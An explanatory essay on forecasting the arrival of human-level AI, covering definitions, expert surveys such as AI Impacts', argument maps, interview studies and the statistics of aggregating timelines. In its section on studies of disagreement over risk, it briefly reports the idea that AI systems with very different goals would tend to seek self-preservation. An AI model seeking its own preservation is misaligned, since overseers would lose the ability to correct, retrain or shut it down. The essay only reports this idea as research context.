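# Is human-level AI near? What expert surveys and structured debates have settled, and what a strong case would need

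## What is in dispute, and what it would mean to reduce disagreement

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Computer scientists have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s and have never agreed on a date. Forecasts still differ widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the leaders of the large AI companies, who expect human-level or superhuman systems between 2026 and 2029, with a panel of 339 experts, most of whom reject dates that early.

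Researchers have tried to address the disagreement by polling experts, mapping the arguments, running forecasting tournaments and asking opponents to work out together where they disagree. Much of this work also covers a separate dispute, over whether human-level AI would bring catastrophe. People who agree on when such AI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will go well.

The arrival of human-level AI is hard to date partly because it will happen at most once. There are no past cases from which to estimate how many years of work it takes or to judge who predicts it well. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared the task with what psychologists know about expert judgment. Experts tend to do well on repeated problems that break into parts and give quick feedback, but this problem is unique and most people who attempt it get no feedback.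 They add that people forecast "grind" (steady work and money) tolerably well and new insights badly, and it is unclear how much of each human-level AI still needs.

The other obstacle is that people who name a date often mean different events.

### Three definitions of the target

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both targets, the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to disregard work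 in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, set a different target. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that covers only non-physical work and may cost more than the people it outperforms.

| | HLMI | Full automation of labor | AGI (expert panel) |
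|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | Every mainly non-physical occupation, and at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in it |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Cost | Below human labor | Below human labor | Up to five times human labor |
| Availability | Feasible | Feasible | On sale |

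A system could meet the panel's definition of AGI without meeting either AI Impacts definition. An example would be a system on sale next year that outperforms nearly all accountants, lawyers and programmers at their desk work, but has no body and costs twice what they earn. It would not be HLMI, because it costs too much and cannot wire a house. Labor would not be fully automatable either, because surgeons and truck drivers would still have work. Conversely, if a laboratory could build cheap machines for every task but sold none of them, both AI Impacts definitions would be met and the panel's would not.

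Respondents expect full automation of labor decades after HLMI, although the two look close and a literal reading might even put full automation first, since a machine could beat surgeons at surgery as a whole while losing to them at one small part of it. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the latest round, the dates for a 50% chance were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know why such a gap keeps appearing. They suggest that some people may read the question about occupations as requiring adoption, against its wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, does describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment.

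The same label can also mean different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used HLMI for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is both too strict and too loose. The question requires robotics, which lags behind, but not the ability to work toward a goal over a long period, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

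In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. According to a Romanian press account, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. All the respondents were judging the same year's systems. Some may have disagreed about what those systems can do, but "wide range" and "well-trained" are vague enough that two people could agree on every fact and still answer differently.

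The poll supports no stronger conclusion than that. The 22.3% is 23 of 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and nothing suggests that this one was random. Some answers also look careless. Only 19.4% said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three respondents said that AGI already exists but did not say that current methods are enough to reach it.

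Better definitions would remove some of the dispute, but Sarma and colleagues think much of it would remain, because people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. They offer this as a judgment about the field, not a measurement.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

In this literature, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have arrived, but very different distributions can have the same median.

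Suppose Anna and Ben both give 2045 as their median date for human-level AI. Anna thinks there is a 25% chance it arrives by 2030 and a fair chance it doesn't arrive this century. Ben puts the chance by 2030 at 3% and is nearly certain it will arrive by 2070. Their answers would look the same in a survey that records only medians, but the difference between them matters a great deal to a government deciding what to have ready by 2030, because Anna thinks arrival by then is about eight times as likely as Ben does.

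Anna is also more uncertain than Ben, but that describes the spread of her own forecast, while disagreement is the difference between her forecast and his. Averaging forecasts makes the two easy to confuse, because a group of people who are all unsure can produce the same broad curve as a group who are each sure of a different decade. In the simplest accounting, the variance of the pooled curve is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Murphy and colleagues calculated a split of this kind for their panel, using every question that let forecasters express their own uncertainty. They found that 49% of the variation lay within forecasters and 51% between them. Most of those questions concern AI's uses and effects rather than the date of human-level AI, so the split for timelines could differ.

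A debate may help if Anna knows something Ben does not, but if both are unsure because nobody knows the answer, talking longer will not remove their uncertainty.

Survey charts show another kind of spread, the statistical error in the average. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the band around the aggregate HLMI forecast was narrower than the year before. Grace and colleagues warn that it narrowed because a larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average respondent's view, not because respondents had moved closer together.

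### What a survey or a debate can achieve

The most modest aim is to find out what a given group believes. This requires a clear question and a representative sample, and it can succeed completely even if everyone in the group is wrong.

Convergence means that people's forecasts move closer together, whether or not they become more accurate. Researchers can measure it by asking people for their forecasts before and after a debate. Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens, and nobody can score that yet for human-level AI. Researchers can score the same people on nearer questions, such as next year's test results, but skill on those may not carry over to predicting a date decades away.

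A study can also look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035 and an opponent gives 40%. Both are asked about an intermediate event, such as an AI system running a research project for a month without help before 2029. The sceptic gives this a 10% chance, and would move to 55% if it happened and to 5% if it did not. The opponent gives it a 60% chance, and would move to 60% if it happened and to 10% if it did not. Both sets of numbers are consistent, since each person's present forecast is the average of the two later ones, weighted by the chance of each. The two hardly disagree about what the event would mean, so nearly all of the 30-point gap comes from disagreement about whether it will happen. Their forecasts have not converged, but both now know what to watch, and by 2029 they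 should be within five points of each other.

### Why anyone would expect agreement

A mathematical theorem gives a reason to find lasting disagreement odd. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who update by the rules of probability cannot hold different probabilities for the same event if they share a common prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Sharing a common prior means that they would have assigned the same probabilities before seeing any of their evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. The result holds even if they don't show each other their evidence.

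Exchanging forecasts can reduce disagreement because an honest forecast carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose two people start with even odds that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, then read different, independent reports. One report is three times as probable if AI will arrive by then as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of three), so its reader moves to 75%. The other report has a ratio of four, so its reader moves to 80%. When they exchange forecasts, each can infer the strength of the other's evidence. The ratios multiply to twelve, so both move to about 92%, whereas averaging their forecasts would understate the combined evidence.

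Real disputes about timelines clearly violate these conditions. People start from different priors, for instance because one compares AI with past inventions and another with the evolution of brains. They rarely know how much evidence supports a rival's forecast. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 46% answered a moderate amount and 10% a lot. More than half therefore kept their forecasts despite believing that they differed from their peers.

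In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a paper from the early 2000s, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson doubted that differing priors excuse persistent disagreement. They argued that typical disagreements persist because each side assumes it reasons better than the other, an assumption people criticize in others. They called such disagreements dishonest, meaning that people deceive themselves, not that they lie. Some people do reason better and have the record to prove it, but no one has such a record on the date of human-level AI, so this is a weak defense of disagreement about it. A stronger defense is that reasonable people can start from different priors, though philosophers still dispute whether they can.

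Even perfect agreement would not show that the agreed figure is a good one. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and are asked for the probability that the coins match. Each says 50%, whatever their own coin shows. They know that they agree, and exchanging forecasts teaches them nothing, but showing each other the coins would settle the question. False agreement usually has simpler causes. People defer to whoever is most senior or most confident, or they count the same evidence twice. For example, if the two readers above had unknowingly read the same report, multiplying the ratios would have led them to agree on a figure that was too high.

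### Early predictions and what became of them

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes the Dartmouth conjecture as one of five famous predictions.

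In the first poll that Müller and Bostrom list, published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists told Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, how many years they thought it would take to reach computing with adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom read these values off his graph: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. The values add up to only 62%. They may be head counts, with five people not answering, but that is a guess. If so, 37 of 62 expected human-level computing within about fifty years. If the values are percentages and the missing 38% also meant more than fifty years, that was the majority view. Either way, the minority who said twenty years or less were wrong.

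The results of later polls depended heavily on who was asked. At a Dartmouth anniversary conference in 2006, 41% of the 123 respondents thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Three years later, 21 participants at a conference devoted to AGI gave even odds that machines would do Nobel-level research by 2045.

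Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 published predictions of when AI would arrive and reduced each to a single date, counting a poll of many people as one prediction at its median. Predictions often differed by fifty years, and about a third were for dates 16 to 25 years after they were made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had clustered at much the same distance. The data did not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

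Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they used recorded how each prediction was reached, and "expert authority" was one of the options. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of forecaster and found that the groups differ. Among predictions by AGI researchers, 54% placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He cautions that the data are very sparse.

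The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a date can be proved too early once it passes, but no date can be proved too late until human-level AI exists. The collection would contain the same fifteen refuted early dates whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2130. The wide spread of predicted dates does not depend on the faulty column, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded from their review that anyone who gives a date should attach far more uncertainty to it. That applies to late dates as much as to early ones.

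## Maps and lists of the arguments for and against

Armstrong and Sotala reduced every prediction they collected to a date. This let them compare the predictions but left out the reasons, and a critic who sees only a date can do little more than disagree with it. Other researchers have instead collected the reasons and set them out so that readers can examine each one.

### Horn's maps of the debate on thinking machines

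The largest collection is *Can Computers Think?*, a set of seven wall charts that Robert Horn and three colleagues published in 1998. It starts from a 1950 article in which the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that, by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Jeffrey Yoshimi, one of the colleagues, recalls in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* (2004) that they read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. They grouped these into 77 regions, such as "Can Computers be Creative?"

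Horn explains the method in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998). Each box summarizes one argument, and each arrow between boxes is labeled "supported by", "disputed by" or "interpreted as". A rebuttal is a box that disputes a claim, and a counter-rebuttal disputes the rebuttal, so a reader can follow an exchange from box to box and see where it stopped.

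Yoshimi later set three conditions for one argument to dispute another. The first argument's conclusion must deny some statement in the second, the first must be relevant to the second, and its author must intend the challenge. Suppose one person claims that any computer able to pass for a person in conversation can think, and another replies that computers cannot think because they are not creative. Yoshimi would not link the two arguments, because the reply doesn't address whether passing for a person is enough to show thinking. The disputed statement can be a premise as well as the conclusion, and as a debate goes on, people often dispute a premise that nobody questioned in the early rounds.

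The charts concern whether machines can think, not when they will match people at work. One of their best-known entries is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which holds that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them. Someone could accept this argument and still expect machines to outperform every worker by 2030.

### Reasons to doubt current methods

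When AI Impacts compiled *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* in 2019, it left out arguments like Searle's because it was interested in performance. It used the HLMI definition from its surveys and defined "current methods" as known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas".

Eight of the eleven entries concern how the methods work. Two are that intelligence may depend on innate knowledge that nobody can feasibly build in, and that training a system to human level may take more data than anyone can gather. The other six concern abilities that critics consider necessary but hard or impossible to engineer with these methods: building causal models of the world, combining known parts into new meanings, learning abstract rules, handling hierarchical structure such as grammar, applying lessons from one task to another, and common sense.

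The remaining entries compare AI research with other cases. Some tasks set decades ago were still unsolved, earlier researchers had wrongly expected their own methods to succeed, and some fields take a very long time. For the last point, AI Impacts quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who notes that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and physicists first observed them in 2015. Of the two examples of unsolved tasks, effective manipulation with a robot arm holds up better than open-ended question answering, which chatbots now do routinely.

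AI Impacts did not judge how strong the arguments are. It also left out arguments that merely undercut the other side's case, such as the claim that people have overstated recent progress. Most of the entries are not about timing. A person could agree that deep learning will never acquire common sense and still expect human-level AI in ten years, through a method nobody has thought of yet.

The next year, Asya Bergal, who had helped write the list, applied it to timing. In *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, she gave three reasons to doubt arrival within twenty years: a privileged group of experts did not expect it, growth in computing power might slow before researchers got there, and current methods might be insufficient or need impractical amounts of data. The point about computing power bears most directly on the date, since a slowdown would delay even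 a method that works. The other two may overlap. If the experts doubted early arrival because they doubted the methods, counting both reasons would count the same evidence twice.

### Cremer's interviews on deep learning

A list of objections does not show why well-informed people reject them. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about deep learning, the method of training many-layered artificial neural networks that most current AI systems depend on. Eight specialized in machine learning, seven in other parts of computer science, three in philosophy, two each in cognitive psychology, mathematics and computational neuroscience, and one in engineering. Cremer chose them for the variety of their arguments, not to represent the field, so counting how many held each view would mean little.

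She asked for no dates or probabilities. She used the same label as AI Impacts, HLMI, for a weaker target. She meant software that, whatever it costs to run, performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, though no such tests existed.

The interviewees named forty limitations of deep learning. These ranged from adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a network, to the absence of conscious perception. Several overlap, and Cremer did not claim that all of them are real or fundamental.

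A broader split lay behind the forty. Optimists thought researchers might already have all the basic insights, and that more data and computing power could produce new skills such as reasoning and planning. One said existing techniques would certainly work given "evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists thought essential insights were missing and that scaling up was infeasible or wasteful, and some suspected that the easy successes might soon run out. Each camp believed its own view took better account of how little anyone knows about intelligence.

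Cremer then identified five issues that both camps cited in support of opposite conclusions. She called them open scientific questions, but she suspected that people meant different things by words such as "abstraction" and "generalization". People also disagreed about what deep learning is. Each issue mixes a factual question with a conceptual one, and the table separates them.

| What the experts disputed | The factual part | The conceptual part |
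|---|---|---|
| Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively? | Whether a network can reuse what it has learned in unfamiliar settings | What makes a representation abstract |
| Does networks' ability to generalize justify optimism? | How fast performance falls as tasks move away from the training data | Whether success on new examples of a familiar kind counts as generalizing |
| Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build causal, explanatory models with deep learning? | Whether networks can build them at a tolerable cost | When successful prediction counts as having a model |
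| Will complex enough environments teach networks long-term planning? | Whether planning appears in a given environment | How planning differs from a large stock of learned habits |
| Will deep learning support, and require, learning by acting in the world? | Whether systems that only observe fail where systems that act succeed | What counts as a real, complex environment |

The dispute over planning comes closest to a purely factual one, because an experiment could show one side to be wrong once both sides had agreed on a test. Experiments may never settle the dispute over generalization. If a network recognizes new photographs of cats but fails on drawings of them, an optimist and a pessimist can accept both results and still disagree about whether it generalizes.

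The interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and some of the limitations have since been overcome. One was difficulty constructing and taking apart sentences by grammatical rules, which language models now do routinely. Cremer had warned against using her results to judge progress more than a few years ahead. She suggested that pessimists set tasks whose solution would change their minds, and that optimists try to solve them with deep learning.

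### Two studies of the dispute over risk

Two projects from 2025 are about the danger of AI, but both contain some evidence on when human-level AI might arrive. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements that he had drawn from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews.

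He found two clusters of belief, one around AI as a controllable tool and the other around AI as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters correlate with what he calls timelines, by which he means when respondents *want* AGI to be built, not when they expect it.

Two of the nine statements bear on AGI's arrival. Only 27% agreed with the first, that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 to 5, the safety researchers averaged 3.57, the academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The safety researchers' averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. The second statement was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. It combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so two people who both expect AGI in 2050 could answer it differently.

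Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety research worried less, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation was weak. Familiarity with one central idea, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek self-preservation, accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. Scepticism may also lead to unfamiliarity, since people who find a worry implausible have little reason to read about it.

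Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about the risks of AI. The paper's first version sorted the guests' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral. The current version, which covers episodes up to March 2026, separates forecasts from facts and calls the moral premises evaluative. Language models extracted each guest's chain of reasoning, paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and searched for the premises on which they differed. A disagreement counted as a root if settling another disagreement would not also settle it.

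On existential risk, 25.7% of the root disagreements were about forecasts. The expected share was 10.7% if disagreements fell on premises in proportion to how often speakers used them. Causal claims accounted for 40.1%, also more than the expected 28.6%. Facts accounted for 19.0%, half their expected share, and values for 11.1%, also less than expected. The guests were not debating one another, so the figure for facts may be low partly because nobody was there to challenge their factual claims.

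Some of these disagreements are about the pace of progress. The most common reason for optimism in that group, given by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. When Koçak and colleagues compared the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one root disagreement was whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements followed from it. Evidence about pace should therefore shift some people's views on risk, but people who agree on the risk may still disagree on the date.

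The label "optimist" can mislead anyone who reads these studies together, because its meaning varies. An optimist in Cremer's interviews expects deep learning to go far, while an optimist in the podcast study thinks AI will not cause catastrophe. LeCun is optimistic about the risk, but Sarma and colleagues cite him among critics who say current systems lack world models (internal representations of how the world works).

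### One argument, premise by premise

A common case against early arrival is that current methods lack some ability X. To reach a conclusion about a date, say that human-level AI will not arrive before 2035, it needs four premises:

1. Human-level AI requires X.
2. Today's systems lack X.
3. More data, more computing power and small refinements will not supply X.
4. Nobody will find and develop another method that supplies X before 2035.

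People who say that current methods "lack" something often treat the second and third statements as one, although one describes a system and the other predicts what will become of it. They tend to leave out the fourth. In Horn's terms, a critic who attacks the fourth is disputing a statement that the original argument never made explicit.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) claims that people can learn from few examples and that language models remain far behind, needing vast amounts of data to reach human-level performance on individual tasks. This supports the premise that today's systems lack that ability, at least as of March 2026. Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as learning. Training a language model takes far more text than any child hears, but a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

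It is less clear that human-level AI requires X. Developers can train a system once and copy it, so needing an enormous amount of data may be acceptable where the data exist. That need would be a bigger obstacle in work that leaves few records. The premise is therefore stronger for HLMI, which covers every task, than for the expert panel's AGI, which excludes physical work and a tenth of all other work.

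Recent results can also remove an ability from the list. Suppose X is the ability to break down what someone has said. In the podcast study, two reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning that language models had extracted, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196. That counts against the premise that today's systems lack X. Whether it also counts against the premise about scaling depends on how many new ideas went into language models after 2019, and people who accept all the results can still disagree about that.

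Sarma and colleagues write that whether scaling will be enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They also describe a stronger sceptical view, that current systems could not even invent the designs that would reach AGI. This matters for the fourth premise because another method may come sooner if AI systems can do much of the research, a possibility that expert workshops have examined. Test scores from 2025 and 2026 are much better evidence of what systems can do now than of how long a missing idea will take to find.

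If one premise fails, so does that reason for expecting delay, but human-level AI may still be far off for another reason. A sceptic needs to find only one ability for which all four premises hold. Overcoming 39 of Cremer's forty limitations would therefore not refute the sceptical case, though it would be a good reason to distrust the next confident claim about what these methods can never do.

### Weight and selection

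A decisive argument takes up the same space on a map as a feeble one. Horn and his colleagues gave no verdicts, and he reports that many scholars who saw the charts asked him what the answer was. One could go further by giving each premise a probability and multiplying the probabilities, but that has its own difficulties.

Counting arguments is no substitute for weighing them, because the count depends on who has been writing. All eight AI Impacts entries on how current methods work cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and six cite the same 2018 paper. Marcus may be right on every point, but the entries do not represent eight independent critics.

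The forecaster Nuño Sempere describes a different imbalance in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He says that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into counterarguments. He quotes a colleague who compares this to religion, where full-time Christian apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists and so will usually seem to have an answer for everything. A neuroscientist who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will probably work on something else rather than spend years refuting it.

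Sempere's point about risk can also apply to dates. People who expect human-level AI soon have an urgent reason to write about it, while many who don't would rather work on other things. Nobody knows how much this distorts the published debate, and a determined critic such as Marcus can write enough to skew a list of arguments the other way.

Sempere describes advocates who persuade newcomers one at a time, answering each person's objection separately, so nobody sees how many objections there are. A map would show the objections side by side, but it can't include those that nobody wrote down. Horn and his colleagues left out more, because they took only published arguments and avoided tentative ones. A researcher's mere suspicion that current methods are missing something would not appear.

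A reader can partly correct for this by asking how likely it is that someone would have found an argument even if its conclusion were false. If a hundred able people spend ten years looking for reasons to expect human-level AI soon, they will find some plausible ones whether or not it is coming soon. The existence of those arguments is therefore very weak evidence, and any support they provide must come from their premises.

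## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Surveys can reach people who have a view about when human-level AI will arrive but never published a reason for it. Maps and lists of arguments leave these people out. AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions stayed the same over the first three rounds, so the answers can be compared over time.

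In the best-known result, the date by which researchers see a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the latest. But the dates also move by decades when AI Impacts words the question differently, and we learn more about what researchers believe from this than from any single date.

### How thousands of answers become one date

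AI Impacts contacts every author it can find who recently published at certain leading venues. It used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022, and added four more venues in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 21% response rate for the 2016 survey, with answers from 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted. The rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

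Low response rates matter if people with unusual views are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, by its leader Katja Grace, describes several precautions. AI Impacts pays respondents about $50, sends many reminders, and in 2023 described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few people quit because the questions annoyed them. Grace also found that people who had barely thought about advanced AI answered the question about human extinction no differently from the rest, but this doesn't show that the predicted dates are free of the same bias.

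According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations in 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed the 23% of replies that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Grace's FAQ, written before these results came out, had criticized another large survey for apparently excluding 20% of its completed responses. It is reasonable to exclude people who were never in the target group, but with so many mistaken invitations, the 10% rate is only a rough guide to what share of the right people replied.

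The surveys randomly assign each respondent a subset of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor, the version of the question about occupations. Because assignment is random, groups that receive different wordings should hold similar views on average. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible.

For each event, a respondent gives three points on a curve of probability over time. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will have happened within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts then fits the cumulative curve of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and climbs toward 100%, to the three points. It chooses the curve's shape and scale to minimize the total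 squared distance from the points.

Finally, AI Impacts averages the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival within t years, the aggregate forecast from n respondents is

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

This procedure can assign respondents a date they never gave. Suppose a respondent puts the chance at 5% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. The fitted curve reaches 50% more than a century from now, though the respondent said nothing about any year after the fiftieth. The curve also has to approach 100%, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen. This hardly affects the headline result for HLMI, because the 50% date falls within the range the questions cover, but it may matter a lot for full automation. In 2023 the 50% date for full automation was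 93 years away, so for half the respondents it depended on the shape of the gamma curve far beyond the last year they had considered.

### The four rounds

AI Impacts published the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The 2024 dates below are the ones Portfolio reports.

| Round | Answers collected | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labor | Gap |
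|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May to June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | Mid-2022 | 738 | 2059, later corrected to 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The expected date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that interval. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked in both surveys about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. Most of these tasks were expected within a few years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, given the difference between the two shifts, most of the change in the HLMI date was in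 how long researchers thought it would take AI to get from those tasks to everything else.

The full-automation date has been much less steady. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date barely changed, and then it moved 48 years earlier. Part of the reason is that the aggregate curve for full automation is flat. In the 2023 survey, it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. The HLMI curve rose by the same amount in 20 years, or two points a year. If every respondent had added five points to each probability, the HLMI date would have been two or three years earlier and the full-automation date about ten years earlier.

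Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought HLMI more likely by mid-century than those surveyed in 2016 had, but they put the date for a 10% chance slightly later. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in 2022 and by 2027 in 2023. The 2016 forecast gave a 90% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2025, so its absence then does not count against the forecast.

The surveys also age quickly. When Portfolio covered the 2024 results, the answers were more than 18 months old. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the latest figure from a large expert survey, and contrasted it with prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates were in the 2030s. Those forecasts use other definitions, so they differ from the survey partly because they predict different things. The 2042 date reflects what researchers thought in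 December 2024, not how they have reacted to systems released since.

### Every task or every job

In all four rounds, the date for full automation of labor came more than fifty years after the date for HLMI. Some people may have read the question about jobs as requiring adoption, and Grace and colleagues point to two other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Also, before estimating a date for full automation, respondents have to estimate dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they think would be among the last to be automated.

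That exercise may explain much of the difference in dates, since someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has not. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Many apparently thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated.

It isn't clear which answer to trust more. Thinking about particular jobs could correct a careless first answer, or it could make people too pessimistic by focusing them on one job that is hard to automate. If the exercise does explain the gap, many researchers would change their HLMI dates after thinking about surgeons for a few minutes.

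The 2016 results contain a contradiction. Among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia, the 50% date was 104 years away for automating every occupation but 109 years away for automating AI researchers, which is one of those occupations. Consistent individual forecasts would have produced consistent averages, so either some respondents contradicted themselves, or skipped questions and curve-fitting produced the contradiction. Just as oddly, the same group gave even odds of HLMI, meaning machines beating people at every task, within 30 years, but put the automation of their own job about eight decades later.

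### A year or a probability

The other wording effect is smaller but harder to explain away, because the respondents had all read the same definition of HLMI. In 2023, those who named the year at which the chance would reach 50% put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years. HLMI within 20 years was therefore more likely than not according to the first group's answers, but not the second's. Grace and colleagues had already found wording effects in pilot studies and then in every forecasting question of their 2016 survey.

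Nobody knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives the two wordings equal weight. The 24-year figure behind the headline date of 2047 therefore combines two answers that cannot both describe what researchers think.

Respondents could hold stable beliefs and still answer differently about tasks and jobs, because they might take "every task" and "every occupation" to mean different events. This can't explain the difference between asking for years and asking for probabilities, because both questions concern the same event and only ask for different points on one curve of probability over time. A respondent who already had that curve in mind could answer either question from it. Most likely, most respondents don't have one and work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question supplies. For example, they may take the periods 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint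 about the sensible range, though this is a guess.

Alternatively, people may hold a stable but vague belief, such as "a few decades, probably", which fits both 17 and 34 years. If so, the survey measures something real, but the belief is much less precise than a date such as 2047 suggests. The published results can't separate the two explanations, because each person saw only one wording. To do that, a researcher would have to ask the same people both versions, far enough apart that they had forgotten their earlier answers.

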